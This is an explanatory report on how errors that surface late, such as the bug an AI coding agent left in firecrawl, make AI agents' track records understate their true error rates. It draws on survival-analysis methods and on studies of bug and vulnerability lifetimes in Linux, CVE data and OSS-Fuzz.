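# Errors that surface late, and why they make an AI agent's track record look too clean

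## What a late-surfacing error is, and what a track record leaves out

A late-surfacing error is a mistake that nobody discovers until well after the action that caused it. A bug can sit in a program for months before anyone runs the faulty line, and a wrong configuration value can have no effect until a server restarts. Such errors make it hard to judge the agent that performed the action, which in this report is mostly an AI system that acts with some independence. People judge agents largely by their track record, the count of their past actions and of the errors attributed to them so far. An error that nobody has found yet is missing from that count, and the action that contains it counts as a success.

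In 2025 Devin, an AI coding agent made by Cognition, changed some code in firecrawl, a popular open-source tool for scraping websites. The message on the commit (a saved change to the code) described it as a fix that restored the original handling of a setting called "cache". But one of the new lines passed along a variable named cache that the method around it never defined. Python doesn't detect this kind of error before the code runs. The program loads and otherwise works correctly, and it crashes only when somebody runs that method, so a test suite that never runs it will pass. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, report that the maintainer took 42 days to fix the error. Anyone who tallied Devin's work during those six weeks and had seen no sign of the error would have counted the commit as a success.

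An error's latency is the time from the action that introduced it until someone or something detects it. In the firecrawl case, the repair came 42 days after the error was introduced, so the latency was at most 42 days. An agent's true error rate is the share of its actions that contain an error, whether or not anyone has found it. Its observed error rate is the share in which someone has found an error by a given date. Once a piece of work is finished, its true error rate is fixed, but its observed rate can keep rising for years. The gap between the two can be wide when most of the work is recent.

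### From the mistake to the record

After an agent introduces an error, some event has to trigger it. Someone then has to notice the effect, trace it to its cause, attribute that cause to the agent and enter the error in the agent's track record. Each of these steps can take time, and if any of them never happens, the error never enters the record.

When an error is **introduced** depends on what counts as an action. A coding agent may write a bug and correct it three minutes later, before committing anything. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written wholly by AI, points out that earlier measurements of AI coding errors miss these cases. This hardly matters to a team that only receives commits, since those errors never reach it. But a team about to let the same agent type commands into a live database would want to know about the self-corrected slips, because there is no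 draft stage there in which to fix them.

Some errors surface only when something triggers them. The firecrawl bug, for example, could surface only once something called the faulty code. How soon that happens depends on how heavily people use the code, so six weeks without a visible error are better evidence that the code is correct in a busy program than in one that nobody runs.

An error can be triggered and still go unnoticed. In ArchiveBox, a web-archiving tool, the coding agent Claude Code wrote a routine that loads a data file, catches every exception, and ignores them all. If the file fails to load, the program continues without the data and prints no message. Liu and colleagues note that a fix followed within hours. If the routine had stayed, its failures would have left very little for anyone to notice.

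Whoever sees the symptom then has to trace it to its cause. The title of the firecrawl repair is about name clashes in Pydantic, a data-validation library, and mentions neither Devin nor the earlier commit. Liu and colleagues could connect the two because they ran automatic code checkers on each file before and after every AI commit, which is more tooling than most track records are built with. The usual alternative is to search the version history, but *Between the Commits* notes that this can pick out a commit that only reformatted the code, or one that mixed several unrelated changes.

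Errors are harder to date in systems where several language-model agents work together. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a failure can start in an early step whose effects spread through later ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared methods for finding the origin of known failures, and all of them were markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. Identifying the agent is enough to add the failure to its track record, but measuring how long the error went unnoticed also requires identifying the step, which shows when the error was made.

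An error counts against a model's record only if someone attributes it to the model. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the Linux kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference about a patch that had gone into version 6.15 of the kernel under his name. A language model had written the whole patch, including its description, and Levin had reviewed and tested it. The maintainer who accepted the patch, nevets, missed that it removed a performance annotation, "because I thought Sasha had written it" (nevets, 2025, *ReviewGPT*, a comment under the article). On reflection, nevets decided the removal was probably harmless. If it had been a bug, it would have counted against Levin and not the model. LWN, which published Corbet's article, later described a proposal for a tag that names the tool used to write a patch.

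Without such tags, there is often no way to tell which work an agent did. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) found visible signs of AI in 8.4% of 23,237 pull requests (proposed code changes), but in 68.8% of those sampled from one project, the database ClickHouse. Some projects keep these markers and others remove them, so a missing marker doesn't rule out AI use. An unmarked action is missing from both the count of actions and the count of errors, so an agent's error rate is distorted only if marked and unmarked work differ in quality or in how often their errors are discovered. The direction of any distortion is not obvious.

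A track record contains only what its keeper decided to count. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares agents by revert rate, the share of commits that somebody later undoes. The firecrawl repair removed a single argument, so a count of reverts would probably not include it. Liu and colleagues complain that most existing research looks at task completion, acceptance or immediate correctness. Records of that kind end even earlier, before a late error can surface.

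A track record can also greatly overstate a code author's errors if it counts every complaint about the code as one. Wright, Chen and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *InEx-Bug*, read 377 reports filed against widely used JavaScript packages and judged that 222 of them (58.9%) described no bug.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers use stricter terms for the middle of this chain, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. The undefined variable in firecrawl was a fault. When somebody called the method, the fault put the program into a wrong state (an error), and the caller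 saw a crash (a failure).

In ordinary speech, and in the phrase "error rate", an agent's error is the mistake itself, which is called a fault in this vocabulary. This report uses the ordinary sense everywhere except in the next few paragraphs, which use the strict terms to show where the delay occurs.

A fault is dormant until something activates it, and what programmers call a latent bug is normally a dormant fault. The system's state is still correct at this stage, and all of the delay comes before the trigger. Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the faults left in large, complex software depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. This makes a track record less reliable, because the bugs that get past testing tend to be the ones that surface late.

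Silent data corruption is one stage further along. The fault has already acted and the stored data are wrong, but no check has flagged them. Avižienis and colleagues use the word "latent" only for an error that is present but undetected. If the system gives a user the wrong data without a warning, they call that an unsignaled failure. Here the delay comes after the trigger, and the damage can grow until the error is detected.

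Configuration drift, in which settings move away from their intended values over many small changes, is harder to place in the taxonomy. The taxonomy includes configuration faults, which are wrong settings of parameters that affect things like storage, networking or security, and each wrong setting in a drifted system is one of these. Like a bug, it may lie dormant until a restart or a surge of traffic activates it. But drift makes the fault harder to trace. If twelve people and two agents each made small changes to the configuration over a year, there may be no single action that caused the fault.

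### Late, never, or getting worse

An error that will surface next month looks the same today as one that never will, and waiting exposes only the first. *Latent Mutants* (Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis, 2025) gives some idea of how undetected errors can split between the two kinds. The researchers planted 131,308 small artificial changes in 13 open-source Java projects, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The projects' own tests ran 14,747 of these changes without catching them. The researchers then carried the missed changes forward through each project's real history and reran the tests as the code evolved.

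Of the 10,383 planted changes with a known outcome, later tests caught 364 (3.5%) within a year, after 104 days on average. Developers overwrote or deleted another 4,963 (47.8%) before any test caught them, and 5,056 (48.7%) went more than a year without detection. The 104-day average underestimates the typical delay because it excludes changes that took longer than a year to catch, which made up about 43% of all the planted changes that later tests ever caught.

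These percentages can't be applied directly to real bugs, because some of the planted changes don't affect what a program does, so there was nothing to detect, and because real programs have users who notice things that tests miss. Still, a large share of the errors that tests miss may never be found, and waiting longer would not add those to a track record.

A rising count of known errors can mean that an agent is getting worse or that people are finding its old mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes in January and then stops working. Its users know of 3 errors by the end of the month and 11 by July, so the observed error rate has more than tripled even though the agent has done no more work. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to group actions into cohorts by the month in which the agent took them, then compare the cohorts at the same age, such as January's work after thirty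 days with June's work after thirty days. If June's work has more known errors, the agent may have declined, though it may also have had harder tasks or stricter reviewers. Without this comparison, an agent that is getting worse can even seem to improve, because people have had the least time to find errors in its newest and worst work.

Deliberately delayed harm is a separate problem, because whoever plants it can time it for after the checks have ended. Examples include logic bombs and timing bombs, which Avižienis and colleagues class as malicious faults.

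### Two hard cases

Some code is correct when the agent writes it and breaks when its surroundings change. *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) gives the example of software that works until the system it runs on upgrades a library. Researchers call such bugs extrinsic, while intrinsic bugs come from the project's own code. An extrinsic bug has no commit that introduced it, so its latency has no starting point. By the definition of the true error rate above, the agent's action contained no error, so the bug should stay out of its record.

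This exclusion is sizeable. Wright and colleagues found 105 intrinsic and 37 extrinsic bugs in their sample, so about a quarter of the real bugs were extrinsic. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) argues that software engineers learn to look for the origin of bugs almost exclusively in code changes. A record-keeper with that habit will blame the code's last author for many bugs that someone else caused.

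It is harder to judge whether the agent made an error when it should have seen the change coming. If a project's rules require a fixed version for every library and the agent left one open, the omission was a mistake from the start, even though the code worked at the time. Avižienis and colleagues count failures to act among the faults that people introduce. A reasonable test is whether a careful reviewer, using only what was knowable at the time, could have called the action wrong.

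A real bug can disappear by accident. Suppose an agent writes a faulty function, nobody ever runs it, and two months later a colleague deletes the whole file for unrelated reasons. Almost half of the changes that Sohn and colleagues followed ended in roughly this way. The agent's action contained an error, so it belongs in the true error rate, but it will almost certainly never be counted in the observed one. Even a study designed to follow defects over time may not distinguish such a deletion from a fix. Liu and colleagues classify an issue as resolved when its file no longer exists, and they acknowledge that this need not mean someone fixed it deliberately.

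The bug hurt nobody only because the colleague happened to be deleting files. That luck may not repeat next month in another codebase, so a forecast of the agent's performance should count the error. An estimate of the damage the agent has done so far can fairly leave it out.

So the right count depends partly on who is using the record. A maintainer uses an author's record to decide how closely to read a patch, as nevets did with Levin's. A team choosing between coding agents may compare their revert rates. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports lower rates for Claude Code and Aider than for human developers, and a modestly higher rate for OpenHands, but suggests that much of the difference comes from the kind of task people give each agent. Companies also use records to decide which actions an agent may take without asking first. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted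 dependence and measure it by how little one side has done to protect itself against the other's failures. By that measure, a team that drops a review step because the record looks clean has raised its trust in the agent, and it has also removed a check that might have caught a hidden error.

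## How large the bias is

A track record understates an agent's errors more when errors take longer to surface and when the agent's actions are more recent. Let p be the true error rate, and let F(a) be the share of errors that surface within a days of the action. An action taken a days ago contains an error with probability p, and an error that old has surfaced with probability F(a), so the record shows the action as an error with probability p × F(a).

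A real record mixes actions of many ages, so the observed error rate is the average of p × F(a) over all of them. If p is the same for every action, this simplifies to

observed error rate = p × φ

where φ (phi) is the average of F(a) over the ages of all the actions. It is also the observed fraction, the share of all errors made so far that people have found so far. Suppose an agent took 100 actions ten days ago and another 100 actions a hundred days ago, and that 10% of errors surface within ten days and 70% within a hundred. Then φ is 0.4. If p is 5%, the 200 actions contain ten errors on average, people know of four, and the observed error rate is 2%.

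### Steady work

To calculate φ for a longer record, one needs a shape for F. The simplest assumption is that a hidden error is equally likely to surface on any day, however long it has been there. Latency then follows an exponential distribution, F(a) = 1 − e^(−a/τ), where τ (tau) is the mean latency. If the agent does the same amount of work every day for T days, the ages of its actions spread evenly between 0 and T, and averaging F over that range gives

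φ = 1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

The table uses a mean latency of 90 days, which is only an illustration, since measured latencies vary widely.

| Length of record | φ | Observed error rate if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.15 | 0.3% |
| 90 days | 0.37 | 0.7% |
| 180 days | 0.57 | 1.1% |
| 1 year | 0.76 | 1.5% |
| 2 years | 0.88 | 1.8% |
| 5 years | 0.95 | 1.9% |

Even after two years, an eighth of the errors are still hidden, because the agent keeps taking new actions and the errors in those have had little time to surface.

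The table also shows why a new agent looks better than an old one with the same p. If both have a true error rate of 2%, an agent with a one-year record has an observed rate of 1.5%, and one that started a month ago has 0.3%. Even if the new agent's true rate were 8%, it would still look better, at 1.2%. If a team switches to a new version of its agent every 90 days and starts a new record each time, φ for the current version never exceeds 0.37. Comparing cohorts at the same age removes the new agent's advantage, as long as both agents' errors surface equally fast.

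### Growing work

When an agent's workload grows, recent actions make up more of its record. If the volume of work grows exponentially at a rate g per day, the ages of the actions in a long record have the density g e^(−ga), and the average of F over those ages is

φ = 1/(1 + gτ)

The length of the record, T, no longer appears. With steady work φ slowly approaches 1, but with exponential growth it levels off below 1 while the growth lasts. If the workload doubles every 90 days and the mean latency is also 90 days, φ reaches 0.56 after a year, compared with 0.76 for steady work, and levels off at about 0.59. If the workload doubles every 30 days, φ levels off at 0.32. Once growth slows, φ rises, so the observed error rate goes up even though the agent works as well as before.

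Epidemiologists face this problem early in an outbreak, when dividing deaths by confirmed cases understates how deadly a disease is because some patients who will die are still alive. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) derived the same factor for deaths and tried it on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. Using data up to 27 March, the paper estimated that 18.1% of confirmed cases would die (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%). The final figure was 17.2%. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2019) put the factor at 0.76 for an Ebola outbreak that doubles every 20 days, with an average of nine days from notification to death.

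The bias depends on the shape of the delay distribution as well as its mean. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* gives the example of a three-week delay in an epidemic that doubles every two weeks, where the crude rate is too low by a factor of about 2.8. That factor assumes every death takes exactly three weeks. If delays are exponential with the same mean, the factor is about 2.0. *Delay-Adjusted Age-Specific COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates in a High Testing Setting*, a study of South Korea, uses a more general formula, (1 + gτv²)^(−1/v²) in the notation used here, where v is the standard deviation of the delay divided by its mean. For an agent whose workload doubles every 90 days, with a mean latency of 90 days, φ is 0.50 if every error takes exactly 90 days to surface, 0.59 if latencies are exponential, and 0.72 if v is 2. More variable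 latencies raise φ here because, for the same mean, more errors surface early while the rest take much longer.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

An action that counts as clean today can later turn out to contain an error, but an error that has been correctly traced to an action stays counted. φ therefore never exceeds 1, and delay can only lower the observed error rate.

Unlike ordinary sampling error, this bias always makes the observed error rate too low, and it does not shrink as the number of actions grows. Suppose an agent performs 100,000 actions in its first 30 days with a true error rate of 2%. People will know of about 300 errors, and a standard 95% confidence interval around the observed rate will run from about 0.27% to 0.33%, so the true rate is about six times the upper limit.

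A record can still overstate errors for other reasons. It may include complaints that don't describe a bug, or the team may try to correct for delay by counting only actions whose outcome is settled. Britton and Scalia Tomba examine the medical version of that correction. In their Ebola example, deaths occur after nine days on average and recoveries take 17, so the settled cases contain too many deaths, and the estimate is about 5% too high in relative terms. For an agent, the distortion can be far larger, because an error is settled when someone finds it, but a clean action is settled only after a waiting period. If that period is 90 days, every action settled in the agent's first 90 days is an error, so the observed error rate is 100%.

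### When nobody has found an error

An agent with no known errors could still have a true error rate well above zero. The usual way to bound that rate is the "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons reporting operations without a death or complication. If p is the chance of an error in each action, the chance of n actions in a row without one is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper 95% bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 actions without an error.

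The rule assumes that an error would have been visible by now. If errors surface late, each action shows a known error with probability pφ instead of p, and the bound becomes

p ≤ 3/(nφ)

For 1,000 actions spread over 30 days, with a φ of 0.15, the bound is 2%. Only 150 actions would give the same bound if all their errors would have surfaced.

Nishiura and colleagues made this kind of correction for the 2009 influenza pandemic. Their US data showed 42 confirmed cases and no deaths by 21 April. Without a correction for delay, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 7%. But cases were doubling in less than four days and deaths took nine days on average, so the corrected bound was 21.2%. About 13 cases with known outcomes and no deaths would give the same bound.

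An agent with no known errors also provides no latencies for calculating φ. Nishiura and colleagues had to take the delay from earlier H1N1 data, and a team with a new agent would have to take it from another agent or from human work. The size of the bias also depends on how hard anyone has looked for errors. When a drug is reported to have had no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were and how long the patients were studied.

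### Censoring, truncation and hazard

Suppose an agent introduces four errors on the same day, and they surface after 5, 20, 60 and 300 days. The mean latency is 96 days. Someone who opens the bug tracker on day 90 finds three errors with a mean latency of 28 days, and no sign of a fourth. This is right truncation, in which a sample contains only events that have already happened.

Now suppose a researcher planted the four errors. On day 90 the fourth hasn't surfaced, so the researcher records its latency as "more than 90 days". This is right censoring, which is easier to deal with because the researcher knows how many errors are outstanding and for how long. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes the standard methods, which count each case for as long as it was observed. But the advantage disappears if the researcher drops the errors that haven't surfaced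 yet, because leaving out censored data is equivalent to truncating it, as Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*.

Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, measured the effect of such an omission. In a sample of about 350,000 lines of code, three quarters had not been removed when the data ended. When Gurov analyzed only the removed lines, just one of fifteen features had a significant effect on how long a line lasted. In a survival model that used all the lines, six did.

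Truncation can also make it look as if bugs are being fixed faster. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced Linux bugs from introduction to fix. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and those introduced in 2022 lasted 0.8 years, but Qu warns that a bug from 2022 has not had time to last ten years. Qu calls this right censoring, but it is truncation in the sense used here because the data contain only fixed bugs.

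Workload growth makes known latencies even shorter, because most errors are then recent, and a recent error is in the tracker only if it surfaced quickly. If the true mean latency is 90 days and the workload doubles every 90 days, the known errors have a mean latency of only 53 days. A team that used 53 days for τ would calculate φ as 0.71 instead of the correct 0.59, and would correct only part of the bias.

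The **hazard** is the rate at which an event occurs among the cases where it hasn't yet occurred. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 hidden errors, of which 20 surface in the first month and 16 in the second. The count falls, but the hazard is 20% in both months, because only 80 errors were still hidden at the start of the second. If latency is exponential with mean τ, the hazard is constant at 1/τ. With a mean latency of 90 days, about 1.1% of the errors still hidden surface each day. If the errors that are easiest to find surface first, the hazard falls with age.

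A **hazard ratio** is one group's hazard divided by another's. Trkulja and Hrabač (2019), in *Hazard ratio*, use a simulated cancer trial to show how much it can add to a comparison of totals. Within three years, 95% of patients on each treatment got worse or died, so the totals were the same. But half the patients on the standard treatment had got worse or died by 6 months, compared with about 18 months on the new one, and the hazard ratio was 0.07.

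Hazard ratios between agents can mislead, because the hazard that an action turns out to contain an error depends both on how many actions contain one and on how fast errors surface. Suppose two agents have the same small p, but mean latencies of 45 and 90 days. At first, known errors accumulate twice as fast for the first agent, so the hazard ratio is 2. The ratio falls to 1 after 62 days, and from then on the second agent's errors surface faster. A study that ended after a month would make the first agent look worse, although the two are equally error-prone. Gurov found that a hazard ratio also changed with age in real code. Declarations disappeared at about half the rate of control-flow lines (such as loops and conditions) in their first 90 days, and at much the same rate afterwards. The single ratio for all ages was 0.83, which was wrong for both periods.

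### When early data can't settle the true rate

Real latencies often have a longer tail than an exponential distribution. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that many faults stay in a system for months or years. In Qu's Linux data, the mean time to a fix was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years. If the times were exponential, the median would be about 1.5 years, so most bugs were fixed quickly and a minority lasted very long.

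A long tail is hard to see in a short track record. In the exponential case, with its mean of 90 days, half of all errors surface within about 62 days. The same is true of a long-tailed case in which the share of errors found by age a is a/(a + 62). After 90 days of steady work, φ is 0.37 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, too small a difference for a team to notice. But among errors that are a year old, 2% are still hidden in the first case and 15% in the second.

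Early data can't distinguish a good agent whose errors surface quickly from a bad one whose errors surface slowly. Suppose one agent has a true error rate of 2% and a mean latency of 90 days, and another has a true rate of 20% and a mean latency of 900 days. After a month of steady work, their observed rates are 0.30% and 0.33%, or about three known errors each in a record of 1,000 actions. After a year, the rates are 1.5% and 3.6%, and the second agent's rate will keep rising toward 20%. In a short record, the share of errors that have surfaced, φ, is roughly T/(2τ). The observed rate therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio of the true error rate p to the mean latency τ, and any pair with the same ratio fits the data about equally well.

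Errors that never surface cause a worse problem. If half of an agent's errors stay hidden forever, φ can't rise above 0.5, however long the team waits. An agent with a true error rate of 2% produces the same record, at every date, as one with a true error rate of 1% whose errors all surface eventually. The planted changes that Sohn and colleagues followed suggest such errors are common.

Medical statisticians use "cure models" for events that some people will never experience. These models estimate the share of patients who are cured and when the event happens to everyone else. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that this works only if the study runs long enough for the event to have happened to everyone who isn't cured. Otherwise, researchers can't tell from the data whether a patient who is still well at the end is cured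 or will relapse later. They cite a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at an earlier and a later date, in which the early estimates of mean survival could be much too high or much too low.

Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, note that short follow-up often makes the cured share look too large. They also warn against trusting a flattened curve, since a long tail can produce a flat stretch before the late events arrive. For an agent, a flat stretch would be a few months in which nobody finds a new error in old work. Even unlimited follow-up would show only how many actions ever produce a known error, not how many of the others contain errors that nobody will find.

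### What the formula assumes

The formula p × φ depends on several assumptions, and most of the ways they can fail make the observed rate even lower than p × φ. In this table, p is the average true error rate over the whole record, and φ is calculated from the latencies the team expected.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Observed rate compared with p × φ |
|---|---|---|
| The true error rate stays constant | The agent has recently got worse, so the extra errors are young | Lower (higher if the agent has improved) |
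| Errors surface at the expected speed | Users leave, or the team drops a review step | Lower (higher if detection improves) |
| Someone keeps using and watching the work | A project shuts down and its actions stay in the record as clean | Lower |
| People trace each error to the right agent | They blame another author or the environment | Lower |
| The record contains only the agent's own errors | It includes false complaints or other people's bugs | Higher, possibly above p itself |
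| A faulty action contains one error | Some contain several, and the first to surface marks the action | Higher |

Standard survival methods treat a case that drops out of observation, such as an action whose code is deleted, as if it had the same prospects as the cases that remain. Clark and colleagues call this assumption noninformative censoring. If developers tend to delete the code they trust least, the deleted actions contained more errors than the surviving ones, and an error rate estimated from the survivors will be too low.

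The rule of three also assumes that actions are independent. This is often untrue of code, because lines written together tend to have the same outcome. When Gurov allowed for this correlation within each repository, the confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide. If an agent's 1,000 clean actions were all copied from 50 templates, and the copies of each template were either all correct or all faulty, they would amount to 50 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate would then be about 6% instead of 0.3%, even if every error surfaced immediately.

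## How long software bugs stay hidden

To estimate φ, a team needs to know how fast errors surface. Researchers have measured this for software since at least 2001, and their typical figures range from five days to about four years. Much of that range comes from differences in which bugs the researchers could see and when they started and stopped timing them.

### The Linux kernel's own record

When Linux kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a line to the commit that begins with "Fixes:" and names the commit that introduced the bug. Qu collected every such pair since the kernel moved to git, its version-control system, in April 2005. This gave 125,183 bugs, and each bug's lifetime is the time from the faulty commit to the fix.

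Qu reports a mean bug lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. Developers fixed 57% of the bugs within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. An exponential distribution with the same mean would put 38% in the first year and less than 1% beyond ten years. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* reports a similar pattern for 16 Java and Python projects, with a spike of same-day fixes, a broad hump at roughly 4 to 17 months, and more very old bugs than the best-fitting exponential curve predicts.

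One of the oldest bugs was in netfilter, the kernel's packet-filtering code. In August 2006 a developer fixed a deadlock there by removing a line, which created a memory leak that went unfixed for 19 years. Reproducing the leak required running one particular test script in a loop for about 20 minutes, and apparently nobody had done that before.

Only about 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix carry the tag. Qu suspects that the tagged bugs are more serious than the rest. Recently introduced bugs may also be easier to trace to their origin, so the missing fixes could shift the figures in either direction.

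Qu first analyzed a smaller sample of 9,876 bugs, all fixed in 2025. Their mean lifetime was 2.8 years and their median 1.0, and 19.4% had lasted more than five years. When the full history gave lower figures, Qu concluded that very old bugs had skewed the 2025 sample. But the full history is also biased, toward short lifetimes, because the git record starts in 2005. A bug fixed in 2014 can have a recorded lifetime of at most nine years, compared with twenty for a bug fixed in 2025.

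Suppose a project's developers introduce 100 bugs a year, fix 50 of them immediately and fix the other 50 after exactly ten years, so the true mean lifetime is five years. In year 20 they fix 50 new bugs and 50 ten-year-old ones, so the mean lifetime of the bugs fixed that year is also five years. But the log of all 20 years contains 1,000 quick fixes and only 500 slow ones, because the slow bugs from the second decade are still in the code. The mean lifetime in the full log is therefore 3.3 years instead of five.

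A single year's fixes can also give a misleading estimate. If developers are using new tools to clear a backlog of old bugs, the mean time that fixed bugs had stayed hidden rises for a while. This may have happened in the kernel's networking code, where the mean was 5.2 years for the 2025 fixes and 2.9 years for the full history. For graphics drivers, it was 1.4 years in both. Unless 2025 was unusual for the kernel as a whole, the 2025 mean of 2.8 years is a better estimate than the full-history mean of 2.1 years.

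Comparisons between the years in which bugs were introduced are even less reliable. Because truncation distorts average lifetimes, Qu prefers to compare the share of bugs fixed within a year. That share is 0% for bugs introduced in 2010, 31% for 2014, 54% for 2018 and 69% for 2022. Qu calls this real progress and credits better automated testing.

The zero can't be right, because Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014) tracked faults through the kernel releases of 2003 to 2011 without relying on tags, and found that about half of those introduced in the later releases were gone within a year (*Faults in Linux 2.6*). Most likely, few developers were writing the tag yet in 2010 and 2011, so Qu's data would miss the 2010 bugs that were fixed promptly and include only those that survived until the tag caught on. The 31% for 2014 may be too low for the same reason.

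The 69% for 2022 is too high, because it counts only bugs that developers had fixed by January 2026. About 7,650 of the 11,090 known bugs from that year had a fix within a year. If another 2,000 turn up later, the share will drop to 58%, not far above the figure for 2018. Kernel developers may well have become faster, but these percentages exaggerate how much.

### Counting bugs that nobody has fixed yet

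A list of fixes leaves out every bug that is still in the code. Two studies of older kernels avoided this by running automatic checkers over a long series of releases and recording when each bug appeared and disappeared. A bug still present in the last release counts as right-censored.

Both studies used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies together the chances of surviving each successive period. Suppose a checker flags 100 bugs. Developers fix 20 within a year, and another 30 are still there when the data end but are only a year old. The remaining 50 are older, and developers fixed 10 of them in their second year. The estimated chance of surviving is 80/100 for the first year and 40/50 for the second, so the chance of lasting both years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Dropping the 30 one-year-old bugs would give 57%, and treating them as fixed would give 40%.

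*An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) applied this method to 21 snapshots of Linux spanning seven years. It found 786 bugs, 363 of which were still present at the end, and estimated a mean lifetime of about 1.8 years and a median of 1.25. The team's own bug reports may have shortened those lifetimes, because 95 bugs disappeared in a single version after the team sent several hundred reports to kernel developers. Treating those 95 as censored raised the mean to 2.5 years and the median to 1.7.

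The paper also notes that a bug's age is easy to confuse with its lifetime. Bugs in the last version were about one year old on average, well below the mean lifetime, just as a population's average age is well below its life expectancy.

Palix and colleagues repeated the experiment on Linux 2.6.0 to 3.0 and confirmed 3,146 faults by hand. Of these, 751 were already present in 2.6.0, so their age was unknown. The mean lifetime was 2.4 years if those 751 all dated from that release, and 3.7 years if they all dated from Linux 1.0. The researchers estimated a mean of 2.5 to 3.0 years and a median of about 2 years.

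Leaving out those 751 older faults gives a mean lifetime of 2.3 years and a median of 1.3, which is the better guide for a newly written bug. Those faults were in the sample only because they had survived long enough to reach it, so including them makes lifetimes look longer than they are for new bugs.

Even 1.3 years is nearly twice Qu's median for the full history. Kernel releases come out about every three months, so a bug introduced and fixed between two releases never appears in this kind of study. The checkers also look for particular mistakes, such as a missing test for a null pointer, and many of these rarely cause a crash. Qu's list includes bugs that were fixed quickly but leaves out those that nobody has fixed.

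### Security vulnerabilities

Studies of security flaws usually start from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, traced 3,094 of them in 682 open-source projects and found that developers had introduced a third of the flaws more than three years before the fix. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, quote the median lifetime of these flaws as 438 days, and explain that this is the median across projects of each project's median. They add that the figure for ordinary bugs was higher, so vulnerabilities don't necessarily last longer than other errors.

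Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, regard the 2017 figures as lower bounds. They built a method for estimating average lifetimes, checked it against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was known, and applied it to 5,914 in 11 projects. The mean lifetime was about four years, with project averages ranging from two years for the Chromium browser to seven for the OpenSSL encryption library. The lifetimes fit an exponential distribution well, which implies a median of about 2.8 years.

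Alexopoulos and colleagues measure a vulnerability's lifetime from the first commit that contributed to the flaw to the last commit that fixed it, which makes some lifetimes longer. One entry in the CVE list covers missing checks in several Bluetooth drivers, which five commits introduced over eight years. Another covers a memory error that was introduced in 2015, removed by accident a year later and brought back six months after that. Its whole history counts as one lifetime, including the months when the error was absent. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that a vulnerability has at least four contributing commits on average. In an agent's track record, each of those commits might be a separate action, perhaps by different authors.

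In this study, flaws have longer lifetimes in projects with older code. A flaw can't be older than the program that contains it, so lifetimes in a two-year-old codebase will be short even if its flaws surface slowly.

### Bugs that machines look for

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and reports the ones that make it crash or misbehave. Google's OSS-Fuzz runs fuzzers continuously on hundreds of open-source projects. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, analyzed 23,907 of its reports and found that the median time from when a bug was introduced to when it was reported was 5 days. The median was 4.8 days once they excluded flaky bugs, which the fuzzer can't reproduce reliably, and bugs so frequent that they block further testing.

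Keller and colleagues studied the same service and found a median of 324 days. They measured up to the fix, which adds little because developers typically responded within two days of a report. Their median differs from Ding and Le Goues's because the two studies used different starting points. Ding and Le Goues used OSS-Fuzz's date, which comes from the range of commits in which the crashing input began to fail. Keller and colleagues searched the version history for the commit that introduced the faulty code, and dated it for 8,048 bugs. In 47% of the cases they traced, that commit predated the project's use of OSS-Fuzz.

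If an agent introduces a crash or memory error into a program already under continuous fuzzing, the bug is likely to stay hidden for closer to five days. In code that nobody has fuzzed before, 324 days is more realistic. Fuzzers also miss many bugs. Only 9.2% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs that Keller and colleagues could compare were of the same type as a published vulnerability in the same project.

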